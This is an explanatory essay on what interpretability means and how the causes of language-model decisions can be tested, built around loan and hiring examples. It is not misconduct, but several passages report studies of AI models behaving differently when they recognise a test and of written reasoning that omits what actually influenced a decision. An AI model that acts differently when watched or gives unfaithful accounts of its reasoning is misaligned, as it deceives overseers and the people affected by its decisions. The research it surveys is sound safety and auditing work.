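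She argues against post-hoc explanations because they can't be entirely faithful. If a simple explanatory model always agreed with the original and calculated in the same way, the original would be unnecessary. If it agrees 90% of the time, it is wrong about one case in ten, and the person reading it doesn't know which.

Rudin disputes the usual objection that readable models are less accurate. She calls it a myth that they must be, especially when the data are tables of meaningful inputs. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the choice of algorithm made a difference of at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results helped the team correct the data and find false assumptions, which significantly improved the predictions.

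This argument is strong for credit scoring, where the inputs are things like income and missed payments, but much weaker for language models, because nobody has a short list of rules that can summarise a contract or answer a customer's letter. An organisation that needs those abilities can't choose a readable model instead. Rudin herself says that interpretability is much harder to define for images, another area where neural networks have brought large gains. Even when a model is readable, only experiments can show whether people understand it.

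### Understandable to whom, and for what

Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability "to explain or to present in understandable terms to ...", which covers both readable models and post-hoc explanations. They accept that nobody has a satisfactory formal definition of explanation, and propose to make the idea precise through testing at three levels.

Application-grounded evaluation uses real people and the real task. For example, a bank could test whether loan officers find more wrongful refusals when they have the explanations. This gives the most convincing evidence but is the most expensive. Human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks, often with lay people, and includes forward and counterfactual simulation. Functionally grounded evaluation uses no people. Researchers instead measure a stand-in for interpretability, such as how few inputs a model uses. This is cheap but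 shows little unless it is already established that people better understand models with fewer inputs.

They don't think every system needs to be interpretable. A machine that sorts letters by postcode can do without explanations, because its mistakes matter little or because people have tested it well enough to trust it. Explanations are needed when people can't fully specify what they want. A bank can tell a computer to predict repayment, but the bank's idea of fair lending may be too abstract to write down, and the model may have biases that nobody thought to look for. Explanations are one way to make such gaps visible.

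If the need for interpretability comes from a task, whether a model meets that need depends on who has the task. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, in *Interpretable machine learning*, call an interpretation relevant if it "provides insight for a particular audience into a chosen domain problem". They separately assess how accurately it describes what the model has learned. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets* (Araújo, Maia and Pedrini, 2025) summarises Zhou and Danks's view that interpretability is not an intrinsic property of a model and can be sensibly measured only against the goals of a given audience. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, similarly argues that opacity in medical models is a problem insofar as it undermines the purposes of making sure that a model works beyond the data it learned from and helping clinicians make good decisions with it.

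I find it hard to see how anyone could assess an explanation without some purpose in mind, and definitions of this kind make the purpose explicit.

 

That leaves the choice of purpose open, which gives whoever makes it a good deal of power. If the bank's stated purpose is to help its staff answer complaints quickly, one standard sentence per refusal might be enough for the model to count as interpretable. The applicant benefits only if her purposes are considered too.

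### Krishnan's case against the concept

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan doubts that the concept is worth this effort. She argues that "interpretability" and related words have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can say whether a technical property such as having few inputs captures the concept. She also argues that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justification or non-discrimination, and that there may be other ways to achieve those goals. In her view, researchers who treat opacity as the problem mistake one possible solution for the problem itself.

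Her argument also counts against the causal definition. *Against Interpretability* (Pedeferri, 2021), a summary of the paper, quotes her comparison with asking a person why they gave an answer and hearing "how their neurons are firing". That answer might be a correct causal account, but it wouldn't give the person's reasons.

She is right that some aims don't require anyone to understand the model. A bank that worries about treating men and women differently can submit pairs of applications that differ only in sex and compare the results. But it has to know what to look for. Doshi-Velez and Kim's point about incomplete specifications applies here, since a test for one known bias won't reveal another that nobody has thought of. A refused applicant also couldn't tell from a good average result whether the bank had used someone else's missed payment.

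In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) find Krishnan's claim about other solutions compelling but deny that it is a reason to stop defining the term. They hold that a network's outputs already have explanations, so they define interpretation as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. Krishnan doesn't claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept, so the disagreement is smaller than her title suggests.

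### The pragmatic turn of 2025

Some researchers in mechanistic interpretability have also come to care less about the definition. Their field tries to work out the procedure a neural network uses to turn inputs into outputs. In late 2025 a Google DeepMind team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It would measure its progress on "proxy tasks", objective tests that track a larger goal, in this case making advanced AI safe.

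*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) illustrates the approach with Anthropic's work on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, but it had also become much better at recognising when it was in a test. Researchers measured the difference between its internal activity on prompts about being in a test and on prompts about talking to a real user, then subtracted that difference while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The researchers had found something that affected the model's behaviour without knowing in detail how the model recognised tests.

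Nanda's team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a technique that describes a network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. The hope is that each feature will mean something to a person. For months the team tried to make the descriptions more accurate without finding out whether they were useful. When it turned to concrete tasks, it found the technique good for suggesting unexpected hypotheses, but simpler methods did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

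*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that understanding a model and improving a metric are different goals, and that pursuing the metric will crowd out understanding. Another critic, a reader of the DeepMind post, pointed out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their discoveries would change the world. The DeepMind team accepts that its work is now broader than mechanistic interpretability and adds that "Semantics are unimportant here". A laboratory can choose its next project without settling what "interpretable" means, but a bank that promises its customers an interpretable model needs to define the term so that they know what it has promised.

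### Definitions from 2025 and 2026

Other recent work has tried to make the definition stricter. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) require explanations in that field to be causal and falsifiable, and to describe things that exist inside the model. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's. A table listing the bank's decision for every combination of income, years and missed payments would be faithful only in the behavioural sense. It would always agree with the bank's formula, but it contains no weights and adds nothing up, so someone could use it to predict every decision without knowing how the bank's model reaches them.

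Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, complain that the Act uses "transparency", "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably, and offer their own definitions. In one passage, they define interpretability as a system's capacity to model a cause-and-effect relationship in a way that people readily understand. In another, they define it as the extent to which experts in the subject can understand an algorithm's outputs, and don't mention causes. Under the second definition, a lending model could count as interpretable even if only credit analysts understood it.

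Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, defines interpretability by how far an observer can reach "a meaningful understanding" of a model, an event or someone's account of it. The wording resembles Miller's but omits the cause. Zhong calls this a working definition, not a scale for measurement, and says that what counts as meaningful depends on a person's task and background knowledge. Stanford HAI's *What is Interpretability?*, a glossary entry, calls a model interpretable if users can trace its reasoning or understand which inputs influenced the output and why. These are different abilities, since the clerk with the neural network knew that income had influenced the output but couldn't trace how.

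### One property or several

The table compares the main definitions, with the causal one included for reference.

| Definition | What it requires | How to test it | The loan formula | A large language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | A person understands what caused an output | Change a fact and see whether the output changes | Met, once people agree which alternatives to compare | Disputed |
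| Prediction | A person predicts outputs correctly and quickly | Ask about new inputs | Met | Met for some prompts |
| Simulatability | A person can work through the whole calculation | Do it by hand | Met | Not met |
| Decomposability | Every part has an intuitive meaning | Ask what each part stands for | Met, though the weights can mislead | Met for some parts at most |
| Algorithmic transparency | People understand how training behaves | Prove that it reaches a single solution | Met, with a standard fitting method | Not met |
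| Understandable presentation | People can understand the explanation | Real tasks, simplified tasks or stand-in measures | Met for most applicants | Depends on the explanation |
| Readable form | Designers have limited the model's form | Inspect the limits | Met | Not met |
| Purpose and audience | Particular people gain insight into a particular problem | See whether they do better at it | Met for redoing the sum, not for judging the weights | Met for some purposes |

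For practical purposes it is better to follow Lipton and treat interpretability as several properties, though one could argue that most of these are aspects of a single one. Someone who knows how a model responds to every possible change in its inputs can predict all its outputs and answer any but-for question about them, so with complete knowledge, prediction and causal understanding largely coincide. But nearly everyone who deals with a bank has only partial knowledge, and can have one without the other, as the clerk and the man who watches the new building do. Doshi-Velez, in *Why Interpretability*, compares the wish for interpretability to a wish for "good predictions", a reasonable wish but too vague to act on until someone says what would count as good.

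How well the causal definition serves a decision subject depends on what she wants to do. If the missed payment on her file belongs to someone else, she needs to know whether it changed the decision, and being able to predict her neighbours' results won't tell her that. If she is choosing between waiting and looking for a better-paid job, she needs to predict how a change in her own circumstances would affect the decision, which takes the same causal knowledge. The causal definition fits both needs better than its rivals do. It is less help if she thinks that time at an address shouldn't count at all. She then needs to know that the rule exists and what the bank thinks it measures, and her objection would be the same if the rule had made no difference to her own application.

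## Whether the cause of a large model's output can be established

Suppose a company screens job applications with a large language model. The model reads each CV alongside the job description, writes a few paragraphs of reasoning and ends with "interview" or "reject". It rejects a man whose CV has a two-year gap, and he wants to know whether the gap was the cause. Everyone could do the arithmetic in the bank's formula, though they could still disagree about how to define an actual cause. Reading the language model's weights wouldn't give anyone the answer, even if they had every weight, so researchers have to experiment.

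### Three kinds of causal question

Judea Pearl, Halpern's co-author on actual causes, arranges causal questions on a ladder with three rungs. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this ladder to interpretability research on language models. The lowest rung, association, concerns whether A goes together with B. The second, intervention, concerns whether changing A changes B. The third, the counterfactual, concerns whether changing A would have changed B for a particular input. Evidence from one rung doesn't establish a claim on the rung above, which needs stronger evidence.

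A probe gives evidence of association. As the model reads a CV, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and a probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from them. Suppose researchers train a probe on one layer to detect career gaps, and it classifies 95% of new CVs correctly. They can conclude that the layer contains information about gaps, but not that the model uses it. A layer that retains most of a CV's text will also contain the applicant's postcode and the number of commas, whether or not either affects the decision.

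To test whether the model uses this information, researchers can switch off part of the network's activity, which is called ablation, or copy activations from a run on one input into a run on another, which is called patching. Suppose they ablate the activity that the probe relied on, and the model now rejects 500 of 1,000 applicants instead of 600. That activity therefore affects the rejection rate on applications like these, but it may not have affected the result for the man with the gap. The rejection rate would fall by the same amount if 100 rejected applicants gained interviews and no other result changed, or if 250 gained interviews and 150 lost them.

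His own question is a counterfactual, which software can test more easily than human recruiters can. The company can give the model the same CV without the gap and compare the outputs. But it has to decide what to put in place of the gap. Extending his previous job by two years also gives him more experience, and deleting all the dates removes much more than the gap. The answer may depend on which version the company uses.

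Another complication is that language models usually generate text partly at random, so one rejection with the gap and one acceptance without it could be luck. If the model rejects the original CV in 18 of 20 runs and the edited one in 6 of 20, the company can say that the gap raised his chance of rejection from roughly 30% to roughly 90%. That is a good answer, though it gives him a change in probability rather than the yes or no he asked for.

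Joshi and colleagues are more pessimistic about counterfactual claims, which they call "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". They are mainly concerned with changes inside a model, where it is often unclear what an edit means and what else should stay fixed. A change to a CV is easier to assess because anyone can read both versions.

They also ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, comparing the rung of each method with the rung that the claim's wording suggested. In roughly half the cases, a reader could take the claim to be stronger than the evidence. A typical example is a patching experiment described as finding "the" circuit for a behaviour. The comparison required judgement about which rung verbs such as "encodes" belong to, and they attribute the pattern to the field's immature terminology, not to unreliable findings.

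### When several explanations fit

Even evidence from the right rung may fit more than one answer. Suppose every borrower in the bank's records had lived at their address for exactly as long as they had held their job. A formula that gave 2 points per year at the address would fit those records as well as one that gave 2 points per year in the job, or 1 point for each. More records of the same kind wouldn't help. The bank would need records of borrowers who had moved without changing jobs. In such a case, statisticians say that the weights are not identifiable.

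Joshi and colleagues apply the same idea to explanations of neural networks, and stress that what one can identify depends on what one can do. If two iron filings look and weigh the same but only one is magnetised, only someone with a magnet can tell them apart. Similarly, if the gap always appears in CVs together with a shorter work history, no probe can show which of the two a layer registers.

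The problem also affects circuits, the connected parts of a network that researchers hold responsible for particular behaviours. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, presents circuits as a way to explain how components interact across layers, which descriptions of single components leave out. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether a behaviour has only one circuit, using networks small enough to search completely.

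One of these networks had two hidden layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. It could also check whether the first is 1 without the second, or the second without the first. Both methods give the same result for every input.

The researchers removed units and connections in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that each did the whole task perfectly without the rest of the network. On average, they could read each circuit as a set of logical steps in more than 500 ways. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for each inside the network. They found both, in 159 places altogether.

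When the networks' hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations found by the first approach rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, probably because less of the network was idle, but the number stopped falling at about four tasks. The researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

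These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently, though they think someone would have to show why. They also consider the reply that an explanation needn't be unique as long as people can use it to predict and control the model.

For the rejected applicant, that reply is largely right. All 85 circuits give the same output for each of the four inputs, so any of them gives the same answer about what would have happened had an input been different. But the circuits differ in how they produce that output. An engineer who wants to edit the model's weights so that it stops penalising gaps needs to know which account is true, because an edit to the wrong part may do nothing or may stop working on new CVs.

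### Experiments that mislead

Researchers usually check an explanation of a model's insides by intervening on the model and seeing whether its behaviour changes as predicted. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that this isn't enough, and describe two cases in which later work undermined such a check.

Patching can change a model's output without showing what normally causes it. Researchers often associate a concept with a *direction*, a combination of many units' activations, and patch only that combination. Makelov and colleagues patched a direction that seemed to carry a known feature, and the model's behaviour changed as expected. Then they activated a different direction, at right angles to the first, and got the same change. The original result therefore didn't show that the model normally relied on the first direction, because an intervention can activate a pathway that is dormant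 when the model runs undisturbed. Wu and colleagues replied, according to Méloux and colleagues, that an explanation found this way still lets people predict and manipulate the model. That defence is fair if the aim is control, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know why the model rejected him.

The other case concerns sparse autoencoders. If the features they list were the model's own basic concepts, a longer list should keep every feature of a shorter one unchanged and add new ones. Leask and colleagues trained autoencoders of different sizes on the same data. About a third of the larger one's features were missing from the smaller one, which is compatible with that prediction. But they also found that features of the larger one could be broken down into combinations of features from the smaller one, which suggests that the units depend partly on the size of list the researcher chose.

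Ablation can also mislead in the other direction. Suppose two parts of the screening model detect career gaps, and either is enough to cause a rejection. Switching off one changes nothing because the other still works, but that doesn't mean the first plays no role. The but-for test gave the wrong answer about Suzy's rock for the same reason. Joshi and colleagues therefore distinguish sufficiency from necessity, which people often confuse. A component may be sufficient to change an output without being necessary for it, and showing either doesn't show that the component is the only one involved.

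Lin and Liu examined whether researchers state the assumptions that would rule out such problems. They chose ten papers from four lines of research, and one person coded each paper. None had a section setting out its identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. None tested an assumption in a way that could have shown it to be false. Eight relied wholly or partly on a measure of how well the explanation matched the model's behaviour, without distinguishing this from whether the explanation had found the cause.

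Lin and Liu then extended the audit to 30 papers and two coders. Again no paper had a section dedicated to assumptions, and between 19 and 26 gave a measure of fit in place of a statement of assumptions, depending on how strictly the coders' disagreements are resolved. This second audit is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the coders read titles, abstracts and basic publication details, which don't show what sections a paper has. The coders also agreed in only 57% of cases on how far a paper disclosed its assumptions. The finding that no paper had such a section therefore rests mostly on the original ten, which Lin and Liu selected deliberately and don't claim are representative.

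Their recommendation doesn't depend on the count. Economists who claim that a policy caused something are expected to say what must be true for their data to show it, and people who study neural networks could do the same. In the larger audit, under the stricter rule, all six papers on sparse autoencoders made the substitution, but only two of the seven on patching did. Patching is also where researchers have published the most about such illusions, which suggests that criticism has some effect.

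### Sharing out the credit

Feature attribution is a more direct way to explain a single decision. It assigns each input a share of the output. This is easy for the bank's formula after choosing a point of comparison. Suppose the average applicant has an income of 60, five years at an address and no missed payments, and so scores 60. The refused applicant scored 32. Of the 28-point difference, 10 points come from her income, 8 from her address and 10 from the missed payment. If she were compared with her neighbour instead, the address would get no share.

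A neural network adds a further problem, because the effect of one input depends on the others. Some methods average over many combinations of inputs, while others measure how the output responds to a tiny change, and the two can give different answers. If the bank's output is either "lend" or "refuse", raising the applicant's income from 40 to 41 doesn't change it, so a method that measures only tiny changes would give income no credit. Yet an income of 76 would have got her the loan. Joshi and colleagues add that an attribution that holds for one input may not hold for others.

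Attributions can also look convincing when there is nothing to explain. In 2009 neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations, and found "activity" that predicted the emotions in the pictures. They meant to demonstrate that running so many statistical comparisons produces some positive results by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects similar results for neural networks. Feature attribution, probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal analyses have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. A sensible precaution is to run the same method on a random network and check whether the explanation looks any worse than the one for the trained network.

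Someone might instead ask which training texts made the model averse to gaps. The direct test, as with the bank's formula, is to retrain the model without the suspected texts. Retraining a large language model for every question would cost far too much, so researchers estimate the effect from how much each text changes the weights. These estimates are most reliable for small changes to the training data.

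Even retraining wouldn't always show whether particular texts caused an output. Two training runs on the same data can produce different models, because they start from different random weights or see the texts in a different order, so one would need to compare several runs with the texts and several without. And if thousands of web pages express the same suspicion of career gaps, removing any one of them will make no difference, although removing all of them might. Claims about large groups of texts are therefore easier to support than claims about a single text. The company that screens applicants usually can't test either kind of claim, because it has only bought access to the model and doesn't have the training data.

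### What the model writes about its own decision

The screening model also writes out its reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before it decides. The applicant could read this text, but it might leave out something that changed the decision. Researchers call written reasoning *faithful* if it describes what actually influenced the answer.

The usual test is to add a known cause to the prompt and check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic did this by putting hints about the answer into questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that acknowledgement rates were as low as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, both of which are now old models.

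*CRoS* (2026) shows how such a rate is calculated. Its test uses only questions that the model gets right without help, and adds a hint that points to a wrong answer. Among the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer, it reports the share in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence. If the model switches on 40 of 100 questions and acknowledges the hint's influence on 10 of those 40, it scores 25%. The other 60 questions don't count because the model ignored the hint, so the hint wasn't a cause of its answers.

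The result also depends on which automatic judge assesses the reasoning. Three judges assessed the same 10,276 pieces of reasoning, all influenced by hints, from 12 open models. They put the share that acknowledged the hint at 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. Newer models still follow wrong hints, though recent Claude models do so less than their predecessors. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models follow them comparatively often and rarely mention them, but outsiders can see only a summary of their reasoning, so the comparison with older models isn't exact.

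Mentioning a suggestion doesn't prove that it influenced the answer either. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), models chose the suggested answer between 41% and 71% of the time, so on many questions the suggestion probably had no effect. If a researcher then adjusts the model to mention suggestions more often, some of its reasoning may cite suggestions that didn't affect the answer. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found that when models other than GPT-4o reached opposite conclusions on the same question, their step-by-step reasoning usually stayed very similar. If nearly the same reasoning can lead to either "interview" or "reject", it probably doesn't contain what determined the decision.

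*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the applicant's case. It tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions, without artificial hints. A language model read a sample of applications and suggested factors that might matter. For each factor, the researchers produced two versions of many applications, one with the factor and one without, and compared the decisions. They reported a factor as a hidden influence if it shifted decisions significantly in one direction and the tested model cited it as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

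Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, treating the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern, and approved the other, finding that good creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In hiring, the hidden effects were mostly between 3 and 5 percentage points, and those for gender and race favoured women and Black candidates.

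The researchers use "bias" only to mean a systematic shift, and don't claim that every such shift is unfair. The effects are small, and for about a third of them the 95% confidence interval includes zero. The models are also from 2025. But the design is sound, because the researchers measure the cause by changing the application and only then check the text. Someone who read only the rejection would have found a sensible argument about debt and no sign that religion mattered.

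A difference of 3.7 points on 2,500 pairs means about 93 more changes in one direction than in the other. Some applications changed the other way, so a single pair like the one above illustrates the difference but doesn't show that religion decided that case. Establishing that would require running both versions repeatedly.

Some evidence about written reasoning is more encouraging. When Arcuschin and colleagues did not report a factor as hidden for a given model, it was usually because the model cited the factor too often to count as hiding it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) argues that hint tests exaggerate the problem. When models could write more, they mentioned hints much more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings. A hint can also work through the text without being mentioned there, for example by changing which facts the model discusses. *Faithfulness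 as Information Flow* (2026) uses a similar idea to measure whether the prompt affects the answer through the reasoning or bypasses it. On that view, the applicant's religion might have affected the decision through the reasoning about debt. That reasoning would still be a poor explanation for the applicant, who would pay off his debts without knowing that his religion had affected the decision.

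### Readable neurons

The most encouraging development of 2026 concerns individual neurons, the units that make up a network's layers. Researchers had largely given up on interpreting them. Anthropic (2023) explained that many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things, such as one in an image model that responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers trained sparse autoencoders to separate these mixtures.

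In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped to establish that view, argued that it was mistaken. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he now thinks the neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he estimates that, counting positive and negative activations separately, about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. He thinks much of what looked like an arbitrary mixture comes from neurons that extend their job to neighbouring cases during training. One began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and ended up detecting "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

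He calls this a working hypothesis and the audit preliminary, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Researchers at Goodfire, the company where he works, and at Anthropic have since tested parts of the hypothesis with interventions. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, studied a model that sends each word or piece of a word to a few groups of neurons called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Given a description, a judge could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy.

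In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron adds "John" for both the author of the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, but it contributes the same name each time. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and most of those neurons were related to the fact. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that circuits made of neurons can be as compact as those made of autoencoder features.

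These results remove one source of doubt. An autoencoder's features depend on choices made in training it, but two researchers who study the same model will study the same neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that selected neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, and help auditors find behaviours that someone has hidden in it. The neurons detect harmful text better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. An auditor of the screening model could look for neurons that respond to career gaps, switch them off, and see whether more applicants with gaps get interviews.

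Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' internals. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the switching-off experiment on 23 open models of different sizes. Larger models needed more neurons to keep the error within the same limit, although these made up a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number needed for each word or piece of a word rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%.

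That number matters more to the rejected applicant than the 90%. In Lipton's terms, the new findings make language models more decomposable without making them simulatable. If the bank's formula had 286,000 clearly named inputs, the applicant could look up any of them and still not know why she scored 32. Knowing what the parts do makes it much easier to guess a cause, but an experiment still has to confirm the guess.

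### Which claims the evidence supports

Whether the company is telling the man the truth depends on which claim it makes. The strengths below are judgements based on the evidence available at the end of 2026.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| This model interviews fewer people if their CVs have gaps | Many pairs of CVs that differ only in the gap | Strong, for this model and similar CVs |
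| His gap raised his chance of rejection | Repeated runs of his own CV with and without the gap | Strong, if the company says what replaced the gap |
| The model registers gaps | A probe, or neurons that respond to gaps | Strong, but not a causal claim about the decision |
| These neurons help to cause rejections of people with gaps | Ablation or patching on many CVs, with random networks or directions for comparison | Moderate, and only as an average |
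| This circuit is how the model rejects people with gaps | A circuit that reproduces the decisions | Weak, because other circuits may do so too |
| The gap played no part, since the reasoning doesn't mention it | The written reasoning alone | Very weak |
| This particular web page made the model averse to gaps | Estimates of the page's influence on the weights | Weak, and rarely open to a direct test |

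The strongest claims about what caused an output concern the model's inputs. One can test them by changing the inputs, without examining the model's internals, as the clerk did when he tried different incomes on the bank's network. Such claims fit the causal definition of interpretability surprisingly well, given how little anyone understands about those internals.

It is harder to show that a list of causes is complete. The gap in the CV and a short stay in the last job may each be enough for a rejection. Changing only one of them would then make no difference, so neither would look like a cause. With ten facts on a CV, there are 1,023 combinations to change, and several ways to change each. A company can therefore say with some confidence that the gap mattered, but should be much more hesitant to say that nothing else did.

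To run these tests, the company would also need to have kept the man's CV and the exact instructions, and to have access to the version of the model that rejected him. The man normally has only the CV. If the provider has withdrawn that version by the time he complains, the company can test its replacement, but the result won't show what caused his rejection.

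## The case that published design and training make decisions fair

The man with a gap in his CV can't run the tests that would show what caused his rejection. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, argue that the public can judge whether decisions like his are fair without tracing their causes. They compare a model to a chair. A chair has legs and a flat surface because somebody wanted it to be stable and comfortable, and anyone can understand that without knowing physics. In the same way, people can understand what a model does by learning what its designers wanted, how they tried to achieve it and how well they succeeded, even if nobody can follow its calculations.

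Their proposal, design publicity, combines design disclosure with proof that the organisation applies its model to everyone in the same way.

### Four things to publish

Loi and colleagues illustrate the proposal with a stadium whose owners are considering a face-recognition system at the entrance. The owners and the vendor would have to publish four things:

- *The goal.* The system is there to prevent terrorist attacks. It should also be reliable and fair, and shouldn't disrupt the match too much. The public should learn the reasons for these goals if they aren't obvious.
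- *The translation* of the goal into something a computer can measure. The system compares faces at the gate with photographs of terrorists in a database. The vendor treats letting in a terrorist as exactly as bad as turning away an innocent spectator, so it trains the system to make as few mistakes as possible, of whichever kind. It calls the system fair if each kind of mistake is equally frequent in every legally defined race and gender group.
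- *The performance.* The vendor gives the measured error rates for each group and describes the data behind them. For example, it says whether the training pictures included enough faces of each ethnicity, and whether the system works less well in poor light.
- *Consistency.* The stadium proves that it applies the same rule to everyone who comes to the gate.

The translation of a goal into a measure needs publishing because the same goal can usually be measured in several ways. Loi and colleagues give the example of an airline that wants to predict which customers it is losing. It could count as lost everyone who brought in no revenue in a year, or only those who also took no flights. A customer who flew only on a free promotional ticket is lost under the first definition but not the second.

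A critic could use the stadium's translation to challenge the system in several ways. Suppose 50,000 people attend a match and two of them are terrorists listed in the database. A system that stops nobody makes two mistakes. A system that catches both terrorists but wrongly stops 50 spectators makes 50 mistakes, so it is much worse by the vendor's measure. The first system would also pass the fairness test, because it misses every terrorist and wrongly stops no one, whatever their race or gender. Loi and colleagues expect security experts to object that missing a terrorist is far worse than stopping a fan. They also expect ethicists to dispute the definition of fairness, and campaigners to look for racial bias in the database. The security experts could make their objection from one sentence of the vendor's description, without seeing any code.

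### From a justified design to a justified decision

Loi and colleagues also make a bolder claim, that a justified design can justify every decision that follows from it, including the mistaken ones. They base it on Rawls's account of economic institutions. Rawls didn't ask whether each person's share of society's goods was the right size. He asked whether the institutions as a whole were just, for instance whether they did as much as possible for the worst-off group. The argument can be set out in six steps:

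1. People should judge an institution by its general effects, not by each outcome separately.
2. If an institution is just and people apply it consistently and impartially, the outcomes are just, whatever they turn out to be.
3. A model that an organisation uses to decide many cases is like an institution, because it is a set of rules with general effects.
4. The model's design is justified if its goals are worth pursuing, the translation of those goals is defensible, and the model achieves them well enough.
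5. Therefore, if an organisation consistently applies a model with a justified design, all the resulting decisions are procedurally just.
6. This includes decisions based on wrong predictions. Some errors are unavoidable because the information needed to prevent them doesn't exist, costs too much, or would violate people's privacy.

In this argument, publication lets people find out whether the organisation meets the conditions for a just decision, but it isn't one of those conditions. If a bank publishes a bad design, its critics gain useful evidence, but its decisions are as unfair as they were before. So anyone who cites Loi and colleagues for the view that publishing a model's design and training makes its decisions fair leaves out their requirement that the design be justified.

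Consistency is a separate condition because an organisation can have a good rule and ignore it. Loi and colleagues imagine a hospital that allocates scarce life-saving treatment by a random draw, so that every patient has an equal chance. When the head physician's son needs the treatment, the person in charge gives it to him without a draw. The decision is unjust even though nothing is wrong with the design. They would object for a similar reason if a loan applicant accepted the bank's model in general but asked for an exception. If the bank makes one for her alone, it treats others unfairly, and if it makes one for everybody who asks, the model no longer serves its purpose.

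Consistency isn't enough for fairness either, since an employer could consistently reject every candidate from certain addresses. Muralidharan and Savulescu describe procedural fairness as treating relevantly similar cases alike, and this employer might say he does. Whether he is right depends on whether an address is relevant to the job, which is a question about the design.

### What an explanation of one decision leaves out

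Loi and colleagues developed their proposal partly in response to counterfactual explanations, such as telling the refused applicant that she would have got the loan with an income of 76. They accept that this may help her get a loan next time, but object that a bank giving this explanation takes for granted that it may judge people by their income, which doesn't help her decide whether it *should*. They also object that the bank is treating her as someone who cares only about her own case.

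They also argue that the most important moral facts about a model appear only across many decisions. These include its accuracy, its benefits, and how its errors fall on different groups. Suppose a bank's model uses postcodes, which are closely correlated with race in its city. A refused applicant may learn that she would have got the loan with a different postcode, but race won't appear in her explanation because the model doesn't use it. Someone has to look at the results for thousands of applicants to discover that the bank refuses far more creditworthy people of one race than of another.

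An explanation can also make a model look worse than it is. An applicant might learn that the bank would have decided differently if he had been of another race, and conclude that it discriminates against him. But the bank may have included race in the model to equalise the error rates between groups. Whether that is a good reason is open to debate, but he can't debate it unless he knows that it was the bank's reason.

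This is a good argument against relying on counterfactual explanations alone, but a less persuasive one for doing without them. If a missed payment on the applicant's file belongs to someone else, the bank's published error rates won't reveal it, however detailed they are. Loi and colleagues don't dispute this. They present design publicity as serving the public's interest in whether a system is justified, and say it doesn't achieve everything people want from explanations.

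### How to prove consistency without publishing the model

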